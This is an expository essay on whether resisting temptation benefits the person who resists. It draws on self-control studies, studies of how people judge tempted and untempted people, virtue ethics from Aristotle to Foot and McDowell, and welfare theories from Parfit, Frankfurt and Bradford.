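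In 11 studies with more than 3,000 participants, Kokkoris, Hölzl and Alós-Ferrer examined how satisfied people were after resisting a temptation or giving in to one. According to the University of Cologne's *Did you know that resisting temptations makes certain persons more satisfied*, their satisfaction depended a good deal on "lay rationalism", a person's tendency to rely on reason when making decisions. Resisting the same temptation can leave one person more satisfied than another, so an average across everyone may describe neither of them well.

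### Are self-controlled people happier because they resist?

Psychologists usually measure *trait self-control*, a person's general capacity for self-control, with a short questionnaire on which people rate themselves against statements such as "I am good at resisting temptation". If strain were a serious loss and people with high trait self-control spent their days resisting, one might expect them to be unhappy. In *Yes, But Are They Happy?*, Hofmann, Luhmann and colleagues (2014) tested a version of this idea they named the Puritan hypothesis, which predicts that such people are satisfied with their lives but don't enjoy them much.

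In an online survey of 414 adults, those with higher trait self-control were more satisfied with their lives and had more positive and fewer negative feelings. The same was true of people in the Würzburg study, where trait self-control had a correlation of 0.30 with how they felt when prompted and 0.34 with life satisfaction. These correlations are moderate, and the prompts recorded feelings only when people had a desire.

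Resisting more probably doesn't explain why these people were happier. In Würzburg, people with high trait self-control tried to resist about 35 per cent of their desires, compared with 42 per cent for people with low trait self-control, after the researchers allowed for differences in conflict. Those with high self-control were no more successful when they tried. They also had weaker desires, felt less conflict about them, and tended to have kinds of desire that other people rated as less problematic for the average person. People who say on the questionnaire that they are good at resisting temptation therefore seem to have less temptation to resist.

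Having less conflict accounted for only about a sixth of the link between trait self-control and how happy people said they felt when prompted. Self-controlled people may also be healthier, more cheerful by nature or in steadier relationships, and cheerful people may overrate their own self-control.

Conflict was less closely related to life satisfaction than to momentary feelings. People in Würzburg who felt more conflict felt worse when prompted, with a correlation of −0.35, but they were just as satisfied with their lives. Among people with the same trait self-control and average mood, those with more conflict were even slightly more satisfied. This satisfaction may come from having goals worth protecting rather than from the struggle itself, since people felt more conflict when their desires threatened more goals, or more important ones. But in a third study, of 234 adults, those whose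 goals clashed more often were slightly less satisfied with their lives.

The third study did suggest that self-controlled people handle conflicts better as well as having fewer of them. Participants described three goal conflicts they regularly faced, how they had divided their efforts between the goals in the past week, and how they would ideally have divided them. People with high trait self-control came closer to their ideal, especially when they thought one goal was good and the other bad. They may have managed this through planning or habit, and it isn't clear from their answers whether they had to struggle.

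Resisting might still make people happier in the long run if it helped them reach their goals. Milyavskaya and Inzlicht asked their students to name four goals at the start of term, such as getting good grades or learning French, and to rate their progress at the end. Students who had felt stronger temptations during the week of prompts made less progress. How hard they had tried to resist did not predict their progress, and a further statistical test strongly supported the conclusion that it had no effect. Only 107 of the 159 students answered the final questions, and one week may be a poor guide to a whole term. It is also possible that resisting helped, but the students who tried hardest had the most to overcome.

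Wenzel and colleagues suggest that self-controlled people are better at choosing when to indulge. In their pooled data, people with high trait self-control were about as likely as others to act on desires that conflicted with their goals, but more likely to act on harmless ones. This selective indulgence and weaker conflicts were both associated with better moods. Weaker conflict explained more of the link between trait self-control and mood, and the share explained by selective indulgence was barely distinguishable from zero. In the two datasets the researchers had not explored before, they found no clear link between trait self-control and selective indulgence. One of those datasets came from the McGill students, so this analysis and the McGill study are not fully independent evidence that temptation matters more than resistance. Wenzel and colleagues also stress that their analysis can't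 establish what causes what.

People with high self-control may also care more than others about spending their time meaningfully. Bernecker, Becker and Guobyte (2025), in *High Self-Control Individuals Prefer Meaning over Pleasure*, gave 231 people an unexpected free hour in the middle of a paid study and asked them afterwards how they had spent it. People with high trait self-control described the hour as more meaningful, but no more pleasant, than other people did. The result was similar when 449 others imagined having a few free hours. When another 248 people repeatedly chose between activities, those with high trait self-control again tended to choose the meaningful ones.

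People with more trait self-control found more meaning in an activity than others who had chosen the same one. They didn't simply pick worthier activities, as no common activity was especially popular with people high or low in trait self-control. The differences in meaning were small, with trait self-control explaining 3 to 5 per cent of the variation.

A woman who finds it meaningful to cook a healthy dinner may feel little temptation to order a takeaway, so she might be contented and self-controlled without feeling much struggle. Bernecker and colleagues' participants could do whatever they liked with their free hour, so they had no particular temptation to resist. The study gives a reason to ask people about meaning as well as pleasure, but it doesn't show that they find resisting temptation meaningful.

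### Regret about too much restraint

Kotabe and colleagues' participants expected frustration to fade and pride to grow in the hour after resisting. Over a longer period, people may come to see their restraint less favourably. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Keinan and Kivetz studied regret about choosing virtue over vice, such as working instead of enjoying oneself. They use "hyperopia", the medical term for long-sightedness, to mean thinking too much about the future and too little about the present. People in their studies regretted virtuous choices more when they judged them from a greater distance in time, which Keinan and Kivetz attribute to the broader perspective that distance gives.

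This fits a finding from the study in which people described their conflicts between goals. Looking back on the past week, participants on average thought they had given too much time to the less worthy goal. Even those with high trait self-control would have liked to be somewhat more virtuous. People may wish they had worked harder last week and also that they had worked less when they were young.

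It isn't obvious which judgement to trust. Someone looking back after many years knows how things turned out, and may see that one more evening of revision made no difference to her career. But she may also have forgotten how much the exam worried her, or take for granted the job her hard work helped her get. Keinan and Kivetz's finding about how time affects regret doesn't show that people would have had better lives if they had resisted less. This kind of regret also isn't about strain, because a person who regrets missing parties would regret it just as much if she had found it easy to stay at home.

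Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Eun Huh (2020), in *Exerting self-control ≠ sacrificing pleasure*, argue that researchers too often treat choosing pleasure as a failure of self-control. In their view, a choice is a failure only if it goes against a person's overriding long-term goals and she expects to regret it. By that standard, a dieter who has planned for a slice of birthday cake hasn't failed by eating it. And if the slice would have done her diet no harm, turning it down meant giving up some pleasure for no benefit to her diet, even if she felt proud afterwards.

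## Is it better to resist temptation or never to feel it?

Hofmann and colleagues found in Würzburg that people who say they are good at resisting temptation seem to have less of it to resist. This fits Aristotle's view that the best kind of person has no desire to do what she shouldn't, and so has nothing to resist.

Suppose the woman at lunch has a friend who orders the salad for the same reasons but doesn't want the burger. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls someone like the woman *continent*, because she acts well despite strong desires to do otherwise, and someone like her friend *temperate*, because she acts well without such desires. He ranks the temperate person above the continent one, and the continent one above the incontinent one, who knows better but gives in. The temperate person still enjoys food, but she wants it in the amounts and at the times that are good for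 her.

One of Aristotle's arguments suggests why the effort of resisting can't make the continent person the most virtuous. If her desires are good, she shouldn't resist them, and if they are weak, resisting them is no great feat. Resisting is impressive only when the desires are both strong and bad, but having such desires is a fault in her. Thomas Aquinas agreed in the thirteenth century. He wrote that continence has "something of the nature of a virtue" (in New Advent's translation) but falls short of a perfect one, because strong desires contrary to reason do not arise in a perfectly virtuous person.

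Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also ranks the friend first, because the burger doesn't tempt her. In their model, though, the woman could do just as well as her friend by eating in a vegetarian restaurant. For Aristotle, the trouble is that she wants a burger when she shouldn't. Eating there would spare her the strain of resisting, but she would still have that desire and so be no more temperate.

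### What Kant says about struggle

People often cast Immanuel Kant as Aristotle's opponent on this question. In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant describes virtue as strength in doing one's duty, and he thinks we can recognise this strength only by the inclinations it overcomes. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he imagines a philanthropist who has always helped people out of sympathy. Then grief leaves the man indifferent to other people's troubles, but he makes himself help because it is his duty. Kant says the man's help has genuine moral worth only then.

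Kant allows that helping out of sympathy deserves praise and encouragement, and denies only that it has moral worth. *Discipline and Desire* (Berman and Small, 2018), a study of how people judge virtue, is therefore not quite right to take him to imply that people who find good deeds easy deserve no praise. His concern is the motive, because someone who helps purely out of sympathy does the right thing only as long as her feelings happen to favor it. A cheerful person who would help from duty in any case may find helping just as easy, and on a common reading of Kant her help has full moral worth. In his example of a philanthropist who still helps from duty when grief has extinguished his sympathy, the grief makes the motive easier to see.

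The philanthropist isn't really resisting a temptation either. He has no wish to harm anyone, and has only lost the feelings that used to make him help.

Kant writes that the true strength of virtue is a tranquil mind, and that duty done grudgingly has no inner worth. He does not say that a harder struggle makes someone a better person. Schuster (2020), in *Complex Harmony*, points to Kant's idea of "inner freedom", which allows virtuous people to act well without overcoming contrary motives. On Kant's view, the woman at lunch deserves some credit for her strength but has no reason to wish for stronger cravings.

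### Difficulty from circumstances and from character

In her essay *Virtues and Vices* (1978), the philosopher Philippa Foot tried to explain why both views are appealing. Many people think we deserve praise for moral effort, so someone who finds it easy to be good deserves less. But they also think an honest person doesn't feel like stealing. Foot argues that when difficulty in acting well comes from a person's circumstances, overcoming it can show a great deal of virtue, but when it comes from her character, it shows that her virtue is incomplete.

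Foot's example, as Schuster describes it, is a poor man who could steal without being found out. If he isn't tempted, his poverty makes his honesty more impressive. If he has to fight the temptation, he is only continent. Foot also used the distinction to reinterpret Kant's philanthropist. Grief is a circumstance, and a grieving man needs more charity to go on helping people than he needed when he was happy. But a man who is cold by nature lacks sympathy, which is part of charity.

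Foot's distinction works best for someone tempted to be cruel. A nurse who would enjoy humiliating a helpless patient does the right thing if she stops herself. But the harder she finds it to stop, the worse she seems, and nobody would want her to have the desire just so that she could resist it. Circumstances still make some difference, since most people would think less badly of her for wanting to hurt a patient who had just spat at her.

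The case of a hungry person who doesn't steal is less simple. Hunger is a circumstance, but it makes him want bread, and if the only bread in sight belongs to somebody else, it is hard to separate wanting the bread from wanting to steal it. Schuster argues that such a person can find honesty hard without being tempted at all. To stay honest, a poor man has to give up feeding his family something better than expired hot dogs, and a decent man would mind that. He might suffer as much as someone who badly wants to steal. We can therefore learn little about his character from how hard he finds it to be honest unless we know why he finds it hard.

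A recovering alcoholic fits the distinction least well. His craving is internal, but he may hate it, and it may come more from what alcohol has done to his body than from anything he cares about. Schuster mentions phobias as inner obstacles that don't reflect on people morally the way their attachments do, and a craving for alcohol may be similar. If so, it counts as a circumstance, and staying sober can show great virtue. Aristotle might reply that people form their characters through habits, including drinking.

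If the alcoholic's craving is a circumstance, the woman's craving for a burger may be one too. She didn't choose to like burgers, and anyone is hungry at lunchtime. The more cravings we count as circumstances, the fewer cases are left in which strain is a sign of imperfection. Foot's distinction seems right about cruelty, but it doesn't settle whether ordinary appetites are part of a person's character.

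### Silenced reasons and painful duties

The philosopher John McDowell defended a version of Aristotle's ranking in papers published in 1978 and 1979. On his account, once a virtuous person sees that she ought to order the salad, the attractions of the burger are *silenced*, meaning that they no longer count for her as reasons at all, not even as outweighed ones. She knows that she would enjoy the burger, and on another day that would be a reason to order it. A continent person also orders the salad, but she still feels the burger's attraction as something to be overcome, so in McDowell's view she doesn't see her situation quite as the virtuous person does.

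It is harder to accept that competing reasons lose all their force when doing the right thing means giving up something important. In *Moral Cacophony*, Stohr (2003) imagines a business owner who has to dismiss employees she is fond of to keep her company going. We would think less of her if this didn't trouble her. She struggles because she is kind, and Stohr concludes that a person's virtue can make it hard for her to act well. Stohr agrees with Foot that how much virtue someone shows depends on the difficulties she faces, but denies that a difficulty rooted in her character must count against her.

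Aristotle makes a similar point about courage in a passage that Schuster quotes. He says that the more virtuous and happy a soldier is, the more the prospect of death will pain him, because he has more to lose. The pain doesn't make him less brave, and may make him braver.

Schuster agrees with Stohr that virtue can hurt, but thinks she confuses being sorry with being tempted. In his example, Veronica has to judge an art competition that her insecure daughter has entered and doesn't deserve to win. She judges it fairly and hates doing so, but never feels tempted to cheat. Connie, in the same position, does feel tempted and has to hold herself back. Consuela puts her daughter out of her mind and feels nothing. Schuster thinks only Veronica is fully virtuous, because Connie's motives are at fault and Consuela cares too little. He thinks Stohr's company owner should be like Veronica. If she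 understands that keeping everyone on would ruin the company and leave them all without jobs, she will be sad about the dismissals but not tempted to call them off.

Being sorry to miss a burger isn't the same as straining to resist it. So if Schuster is right, Stohr's example shows that it can be good to feel pain at what one has to give up, but not that strain is ever part of virtue. And few people would think the woman callous for feeling no regret about a burger.

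Some philosophers doubt that the line between temperance and continence is so sharp. *Silencing, Psychological Conflict, and the Distinction between Virtue and Self-Control* argues that, without McDowell's idea of silencing, it is doubtful whether the two differ in kind. Scarre (2013), in *The continence of virtue*, treats the difference as one of degree, with virtue as a form of continence that has matured through practice and habit. On that view, the woman who struggles over her salad this month may be becoming more like her friend. Her strain would still show that she is imperfect, but in the way a learner is.

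### How other people judge the struggle

Psychologists have asked ordinary people the same question, and at first their results seemed to conflict. In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom compared the judgements of children and adults. In their first experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity*, 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults heard about two characters who had promised to do a chore, such as tidying up their toys. Both kept the promise, but only one was tempted to break it. Asked to award a prize for doing something good, 78 per cent of the children chose the character who wasn't tempted, and 69 per cent of the adults chose the one who was.

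In later experiments, children up to age eight still preferred the untempted character. Another study, *When it's not easy to do the right thing*, found that children of eight and nine, like adults, gave people credit for good deeds that were psychologically or physically hard to do.

Berman and Small found that adults' judgements depend on what the temptation is. In one of their experiments, 154 Americans compared pairs of people who made the same good choice, though only one of them had been tempted. Some participants read about temptations that were unwise but not immoral. For example, Linda and Susan both have diabetes and turn down chocolate cake, but only Linda wants it. Others read about immoral temptations, such as stealing from the office. On a scale from −4 to 4, where positive scores favour the tempted person, the average was 0.38 for unwise temptations and −0.86 for immoral ones.

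In their last experiment, 217 students rated the virtue of a man called Kevin on a nine-point scale. In one version, Kevin is trying to lose weight and turns down a dessert. In the other, he is trying to improve his marriage and rejects an advance from his wife's sister.

| Kevin's feelings | Turns down dessert | Turns down his wife's sister |
|---|---|---|
| Tempted | 6.61 | 5.62 |
| Never tempted | 5.11 | 6.68 |
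| Once tempted, but no longer | 6.21 | 5.76 |

Berman and Small conclude that people look for willpower when a temptation is merely unwise, and for purity when it is immoral. The last row suggests how people might judge an alcoholic who has lost his craving. If they see drinking as merely unwise, like eating dessert, they will give him about as much credit as someone who is still struggling, and more than someone who never wanted a drink. If they see drinking as immoral, they will think less of him for having craved it.

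The judgments of Starmans and Bloom's adults are harder to explain, since breaking a promise sounds immoral. McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Most people do not "value the struggle"*, looked for the same result using stories likely to produce it. They asked people for situations in which overcoming an immoral temptation would be more virtuous than never having it, and turned the answers into ten stories. Of the 350 Americans who judged the stories, between 72 and 75 per cent still preferred the untempted person, depending on the wording of the question. McManus and colleagues point out that Starmans and Bloom's untempted child disliked playing outside, so she gave up nothing by staying in to tidy her toys.

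*Temptation and Virtue* (2025), a set of four further studies, suggests that this is part of the explanation. In one, 328 American adults judged people who resisted harmless distractions such as watching football. When the untempted person disliked the distraction, 63 per cent praised the tempted person more. When the story said only that the untempted person didn't want it at the time, the figure fell to 53 per cent. It made no difference whether the characters were children or adults. The researchers think Starmans and Bloom got their result mainly because the temptations in their study weren't really immoral, since there is nothing wrong with playing outside.

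The admiration for struggle also depends on the order in which people read the cases. In the last of these studies, 310 people judged both harmless and immoral temptations. Of those who read all the harmless ones first, 56 per cent gave more praise to people who had overcome them than to people who had not felt them, compared with 33 per cent of those who read the immoral ones first or a mixture. The preference for untempted people in the immoral cases held up in every order, though only about half of the participants showed it.

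Observers judge people far more by what they do than by how they feel about it. In the first study in *Temptation and Virtue*, 141 people rated characters who behaved well or badly in moral dilemmas, with or without inner conflict. Behaving badly lowered a character's rating by nearly 3 points on a seven-point scale. Among characters who behaved well, inner conflict lowered the rating by about 0.1 points, just short of statistical significance.

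People tend to admire the struggle against a temptation like a burger, so many would probably rate the woman a little above her friend. They might not if they had just been reading about thieves and unfaithful husbands.

### Credit is not the same as benefit

In these experiments, people judged who was more virtuous or deserved more praise, not who was better off. Someone could admire the woman more than her friend and still think the friend was better off at lunch.

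Observers may value a struggle mainly because it helps them judge whom to rely on, whether or not it does the person any good. Berman and Small's students thought Kevin was less likely to cheat on his diet in future if he had felt tempted by the dessert than if he had never liked it. According to Business Insider, most of Starmans and Bloom's adults likewise expected the untempted child to be the one to do wrong later. Schuster suggests that people in hard situations may need more encouragement, which is another reason for praise that has little to do with whether the struggle benefits them.

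The philosophical arguments leave the same gap. Kant separates moral worth from happiness, and Foot and Stohr ask what a difficulty shows about someone's character. Stohr's business owner may be a better person for agonising over the dismissals, but it doesn't follow that the agony is good for her. Similarly, people who admire an alcoholic for staying sober through a wedding usually hope he will find the next one easier. Aristotle counts the exercise of virtue as part of a good life, but he would say the friend exercises it better. Anyone who thinks the woman gains from her struggle therefore has to explain why being admirable in this way is good for her.

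## Can overcoming temptation be good in itself for the person who does it?

People may admire the woman for resisting the burger, but whether resisting did her any good depends on what makes a life go well, which hedonists, desire theorists and objective list theorists disagree about. To find out whether resisting is good in itself, one has to compare the same lunch with and without the struggle, and set aside the effects of resisting, such as more willpower next week.

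### Counting strain by how it feels

For a hedonist, strain matters only because of how it feels. Being tempted leaves the woman better off if her pride outweighs her discomfort and worse off if her discomfort is greater, so the result will differ from person to person.

A hedonist can't count the resisting itself as good, though. Suppose a diner craves a burger, but the kitchen has run out and nobody has told her. She fights her craving, orders the salad and feels proud. She hasn't resisted anything she could have had, but she feels just as she would have if burgers had been available, so a hedonist has to say the two lunches are equally good for her. Bradford, in *Failure*, makes the same complaint about achievements in general, which a hedonist can't value more than the mere experience of achieving something.

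The strain also need not make her worse off. Dunkle (2019), in *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value*, points out that the effort of writing feels nothing like a headache, and that an artist may find her work hard without finding it painful. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, describes a kind of hedonism on which the better of two experiences is the one a person prefers. His example is Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being happily confused. On this view, if the woman would rather feel herself fighting the craving than feel nothing, her lunch was better with the struggle than without it. But few of Toussaert's participants would pay to keep a temptation they expected to resist, so people with this preference may be uncommon.

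### Is a resisted craving a frustrated desire?

For a desire theorist, the woman has two relevant desires, to keep to her diet and to eat the burger. Suppose the first has a strength of 10 and the second a strength of 6. Parfit calls a theory *summative* if it adds up all of a person's desires, counting each fulfilled desire as a positive number and each unfulfilled one as a negative number. On such a theory, she scores 10 − 6 = 4 if she resists, and 10 if she eats in a vegetarian restaurant, where she doesn't think about burgers. The 6-point difference comes from her unfulfilled desire and not from the strain of resisting, since she would also score 4 if she wanted a burger just as much but knew that the kitchen had run out.

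Parfit uses an imaginary drug to argue that adding up desires in this way is a mistake. Someone injects you with the drug, and from then on you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it becomes very painful if it goes unfulfilled for an hour. You will always have plenty of the drug, and the injections feel neither good nor bad. You would rather not be an addict, though your reasons aren't very strong. If that wish has a strength of 100 and each morning's desire a strength of 5, the total favours addiction after three weeks. Parfit finds it implausible that the addiction has made your life better.

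Parfit rejects the obvious fix, which is to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. He points out that someone in great pain badly wants the pain to stop and would also prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that great pain isn't bad for that person. Strain raises the same problem, since a theory that ignored the woman's craving because she would rather not have it would also have to ignore her wish for the struggle to end.

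Parfit's own solution is to count only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or part of it considered as a whole, and to ignore *local* ones, such as the desire for this morning's dose. The addict has already taken the morning desires into account in preferring not to be addicted. If the woman has thought about her cravings and still prefers to keep to her diet, missing the burger is no loss to her. The strain of resisting is a loss if she prefers a year of easy, healthy lunches, but not if she prefers to be someone who has faced temptation and resisted it.

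The woman might also be glad of whichever lunch she had. Parfit imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*, knowing he would regret neither. He suggests asking how glad he would be in each case. By that test, if she would be mildly glad of a quiet vegetarian lunch and very glad to have resisted a burger, she is better off having resisted. But how glad she is can depend on how she thinks about the episode, as pride did in two of the studies by Becker and colleagues.

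Another kind of desire theory counts only desires for things that attract a person, not for things she is merely disposed to pursue. This may exclude the addict's desire for Parfit's drug, which gives no enjoyment, but it still counts the woman's desire for the burger, which attracts her a great deal.

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a different way to separate the desires a person identifies with from the rest. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do something, such as eat a burger, and a *second-order desire* as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a wish that a certain desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants a drug but doesn't want that desire to move him, so he can describe it as a force other than his own. Similarly, the woman wants her desire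 for the salad to be the one that moves her. A desire theorist who counts only the desires that people endorse can ignore her craving and still count the strain, because she may fully endorse her wish to be rid of the strain and act on that wish by eating elsewhere next time.

But people don't always endorse the right desires. A workaholic may wish that he never wanted a day off. If we ignored his desire to rest, we would have to conclude that overwork doesn't harm him.

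Frankfurt's work also suggests how resisting could be good for a person. In a passage quoted in *Frankfurt's Theory*, he wrote that a person exercises freedom of the will by bringing his will into line with his second-order volitions, and that someone can feel the lack of this freedom if the two match only by "a happy chance". The woman who resists brings them into line herself, whereas a friend who has never liked burgers is lucky. If it is good for people to exercise this freedom, the woman gains something that her friend doesn't. But Frankfurt was explaining free will, not welfare, so that premise would need a further argument. A woman who books a table at a vegetarian restaurant has also made sure that the right desire will move her, so Frankfurt's account gives her no reason to prefer the struggle.

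According to desire theories, overcoming temptation can therefore be good only for people who want to overcome it. Bradford adds that satisfying a desire is no better for a person merely because it was difficult.

### Bradford's argument for the value of difficulty

An objective list theorist could simply add overcoming temptation to the list of things that are good for people, but that wouldn't explain why it belongs there. The philosopher Gwen Bradford attempts an explanation in her book *Achievement* (2015). Her main examples are feats like running a marathon or writing a novel, but the argument is about effort, so it should apply to temptation too. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives a short version, which goes roughly like this:

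1. Some capacities are characteristic of human beings, and it is good for people to exercise them well. This view, called *perfectionism*, goes back to Aristotle.
2. The will, meaning the ability to exert effort, is one of those capacities.
3. Doing something difficult takes a lot of effort, so it exercises the will to a high degree.
4. It is therefore good for people to do difficult things.

Bradford thinks an achievement also requires competence, which means understanding what one is doing. Competence exercises reason, another characteristic human capacity. She argues that using will and reason in a single process has more value than using them separately.

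The woman at lunch exerts effort and knows what she is doing, but she may not be trying hard enough for the argument to apply. According to von Kriegstein's (2016) *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford counts only effort above a minimum intensity. Otherwise, an activity that took hardly any effort could count as more difficult than an hour of intense work if it went on long enough. Resisting a mild wish for a burger would probably fall below that minimum, and resisting a hundred such wishes would still not count. An alcoholic's effort to stay sober through a wedding would be well above the minimum.

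One of Bradford's supporting examples is about two writers, Smith and Jones, who produce equally good novels. Smith has the usual frustrations. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, and finds the writing agonising. Bradford judges that Jones's achievement is greater. That seems plausible, but nobody would think Jones was lucky to have suffered so much. Even if finishing the novel is worth more to him because of what he went through, he may still be much worse off than Smith.

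Another example is a utopia where people can have whatever they need at the touch of a button and can cure boredom with a pill. Bradford thinks they would still invent challenges for themselves, which suggests that difficulty is worth choosing for its own sake. But it is easier to imagine them climbing mountains than inventing cravings to resist.

The argument's second step is also open to doubt. Von Kriegstein suspects that many readers who agree that the will is valuable are thinking of something like Kant's good will, which a person exercises by choosing what is right. Bradford's idea of the will is closer to Nietzsche's will to power. If the will is an ability to choose well, the friend who orders the salad without a struggle exercises it too.

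On Bradford's original account, a difficult and competent attempt can count as an achievement even if it fails. This oddly implies that a woman who fought her craving for an hour and then ate the burger might gain nearly as much as one who held out. Von Kriegstein (2024) objects that achievement requires success, and that theories which value only the exercise of human capacities give too little weight to the difference between success and failure.

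In *Failure*, Bradford revises the account so that success adds value. She also argues that many of our aims have the form "this rather than that". One marathon runner aims to beat last year's time rather than run slower, and another aims to run the whole way rather than stop and walk. A runner fails if she ends up with what she was aiming against, and that is bad for her, not just the absence of something good. If a tornado stops the race, she neither succeeds nor fails. Resisting temptation fits this pattern well, because the woman aims to eat the salad rather than the burger, and if she gives in, she ends up with what she was trying to avoid.

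Bradford likewise explains the badness of pain as a failure of the standing aim to feel good rather than bad. So on Bradford's theory, an unpleasant struggle is good for the woman because it exercises her will and bad for her because it feels bad. The theory doesn't determine whether the good or the bad is greater.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka agrees that difficult achievements are valuable but puts less weight on effort. He points out in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* (2021) that a novice on an easy climb may be working at the limit of his abilities, just as an expert is on a much harder one. If that were what mattered, the two climbs would be equally valuable and the novice would have no reason to improve. For Hurka, difficulty often comes from combining many precise actions that call for different skills. Ordering a salad, by contrast, takes very little skill. His closest example to temptation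 is a distance runner who wills herself on through pain and exhaustion, which he does count as a real challenge.

In an earlier paper on games, Hurka described a further benefit of choosing a good activity for the property that makes it good. A golfer accepts the rules of golf because they make it difficult to get the ball into the hole. The difficulty of ordering the salad isn't the woman's reason for ordering it, so she would not get this benefit.

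Hurka has since moved further from Bradford. *Event Summary* (Moore 2024) reports that in a series of lectures he measured achievements by how general their goals are, rather than by how much effort or willpower they take. A goal is more general if it involves more people, times and places, or if reaching it means reaching many smaller goals along the way. By this measure, a year of healthy eating is a greater achievement than one healthy lunch. But someone who ate well all year by planning her meals and choosing her restaurants would have achieved at least as much as someone who did so by fighting a craving every day.

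### Effort and the sense of being an agent

Strain might also be valuable because it makes people feel in charge of what they do. Someone who eats a burger without thinking may feel that it just happened, but someone holding out against a craving can hardly doubt that she is doing something. Holton treats the feeling of effort as characteristic of willpower, and other philosophers have linked it to the experience of controlling one's actions.

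An experiment from 1993 gives this idea some support. Bermúdez, in *What is the feeling of effort about?*, describes how two researchers used a drug to paralyse four volunteers, including themselves, who then tried as hard as they could to move. They couldn't locate the effort in any muscle, but they still felt that they were trying. One remembered only a general sense of "I'm trying to move". So people can experience themselves as trying even when they can't move.

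Much like Holton and Holton, Bermúdez thinks that people feel effort when they resist an impulse, in this case an impulse to stop. The feeling of effort helps people decide whether to continue an action, while the sense of control helps them carry out an action they have already chosen. The friend who orders a salad without effort can therefore feel fully in control of her order. The woman may be more aware that she is exercising self-control, but that doesn't make her more of an agent than her friend.

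People can also overcome a difficulty without feeling it. Hurka notes that golfers learn to go through the same routine before every shot so that an important putt feels like an ordinary one, and that distance runners often distract themselves from their pain. Nobody would think less of a runner's achievement because she had distracted herself. Similarly, if the woman turns her chair so that she can't see her friend's burger, she may resist just as well with less strain. If resisting is valuable in itself, much of its value may remain without the strain.

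### Should people look for temptations?

If overcoming temptation is good for people, they seem to have a reason to seek out temptation. By that reasoning, the woman should ask the waiter to leave a burger on the table, and the alcoholic should keep wine in his kitchen.

Bradford accepts that other things can matter more than difficulty. On her view, washing clothes by hand in a basin would be an achievement, but people have better things to do, including more valuable achievements. The alcoholic has an even stronger reason to keep wine out of his kitchen, because he might drink it. But if the woman is certain to resist and has nothing better to do over lunch, Bradford's view still implies that she has some reason to ask for the burger.

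One could accept that conclusion. Hurka says that professional golfers love being in contention late in a big tournament, and that many amateurs play for money so that more depends on each shot. These golfers seek a kind of mental difficulty, and they don't seem foolish. But they are adding pressure to a game they already enjoy, whereas the woman would be adding a craving to a lunch that was fine without one.

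A more promising reply compares overcoming temptation to a rescue. It is good to pull a drowning child out of a river, but that is no reason to push one in. The rescue leaves the child better off than if nobody had helped, though no better off than if she had stayed on the bank. Similarly, resisting might be much better for the woman than giving in, but no better for her than eating in a vegetarian restaurant. This answers the objection, but it gives up the claim that she would miss out on something by eating at the vegetarian restaurant.

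A defender of that claim could argue that a temptation the woman sets up for herself isn't a real threat to her diet, so she protects nothing by resisting it. Only temptations she hadn't looked for would then do her any good. That would explain why she shouldn't order the burger herself, but not why a kind friend shouldn't secretly order one for her. Most people would be annoyed with such a friend, partly because of the secrecy, but probably also because they don't think they gain from being tempted.

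### Pointless difficulty

Dunkle discusses a writer who injects himself with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, before writing an academic essay. If difficulty is valuable, the pain should make the essay a greater achievement. Bradford replies that the writer has other things to consider besides making his work harder, and that the pain will probably make him write less competently. But Dunkle points out that a writer might write just as well in pain, and it would still seem wrong to say that the injection improved his achievement.

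Bradford is more willing than most to accept that pointless difficulty can be valuable. People bake their own bread and brew their own beer even when they could easily buy better, which she takes as a sign that they value difficult activities for their own sake. But bakers may also enjoy the smell of the bread and the process of making something, and the woman gets neither pleasure from resisting a burger.

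Dunkle's own solution is to measure difficulty by how much effort other people would need. Since most writers don't inject themselves with capsaicin, the pain adds nothing to the difficulty. This deals with the example, but it also makes the woman's strain irrelevant. If most dieters would find it hard to turn down the burger, then her friend, who does it without trying, has achieved just as much.

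A better way to keep a role for strain is to say that it has value only as part of a worthwhile success. Strain alone would then be merely unpleasant, but if a person has good reason to follow her diet, struggling and succeeding might be worth more than succeeding without a struggle. The writer's pain would add nothing because it is unconnected to what makes the essay worth writing. Struggling to refuse a slice of cake that would have done no harm would also have no value, and neither would struggling and then giving in.

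This view still has to explain why strain would make the success better, rather than just being something the person puts up with to achieve it. Frostbite can be part of a climber's worthwhile success, but nobody thinks it made the climb better. An explanation could draw on *Not Always Worth the Effort* (Hirji, 2018), which distinguishes difficulties that belong to an activity from difficulties that get in its way. For example, the difficulty of revising a poem again and again belongs to writing, while housework that leaves a poet no time to write is an obstacle to it.

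One way to tell whether a difficulty is part of an activity is to ask whether the person would want to reach her goal without it. A climber offered a helicopter to the summit would sensibly refuse, because she wants to climb the mountain. But if an alcoholic refused a safe pill that would end his craving because he wanted to beat it by himself, his family would worry. He wants to be sober, and the craving is in his way. The woman wants to eat healthily, so her craving seems to be an obstacle too. But for someone whose goal is self-mastery, perhaps for religious reasons, the struggle may be more like the climb.

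### People who avoid the struggle

Bradford's view also seems to rate the woman who struggles above one who has arranged her life so that she doesn't have to. Hirji raises a similar problem about a violinist who plays a very hard piece with ease after years of training. Bradford replies that the piece isn't difficult for him, so playing it is no achievement. Hirji considers whether his achievement might instead be the training, but a violinist who injures his wrist just before the concert seems to have achieved less than one who gets to play. Hirji thinks the ease of the performance shows how far the violinist has developed his ability, and that the same is true of Aristotle's virtuous person.

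Hirji concludes that people have several capacities worth developing and that a person can do better in one respect and worse in another. The woman who resists the burger makes more use of her will, while the friend who isn't tempted may have a better-developed character. A woman who avoids the burger by booking a vegetarian restaurant uses her practical reason, which Bradford also counts as a characteristic human capacity.

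That is fairer to people who plan ahead, but it doesn't settle who is better off. The planner also avoids the strain. The woman who resists is better off only if the extra exercise of her will is worth more than her discomfort and whatever the planner gains by thinking ahead combined.

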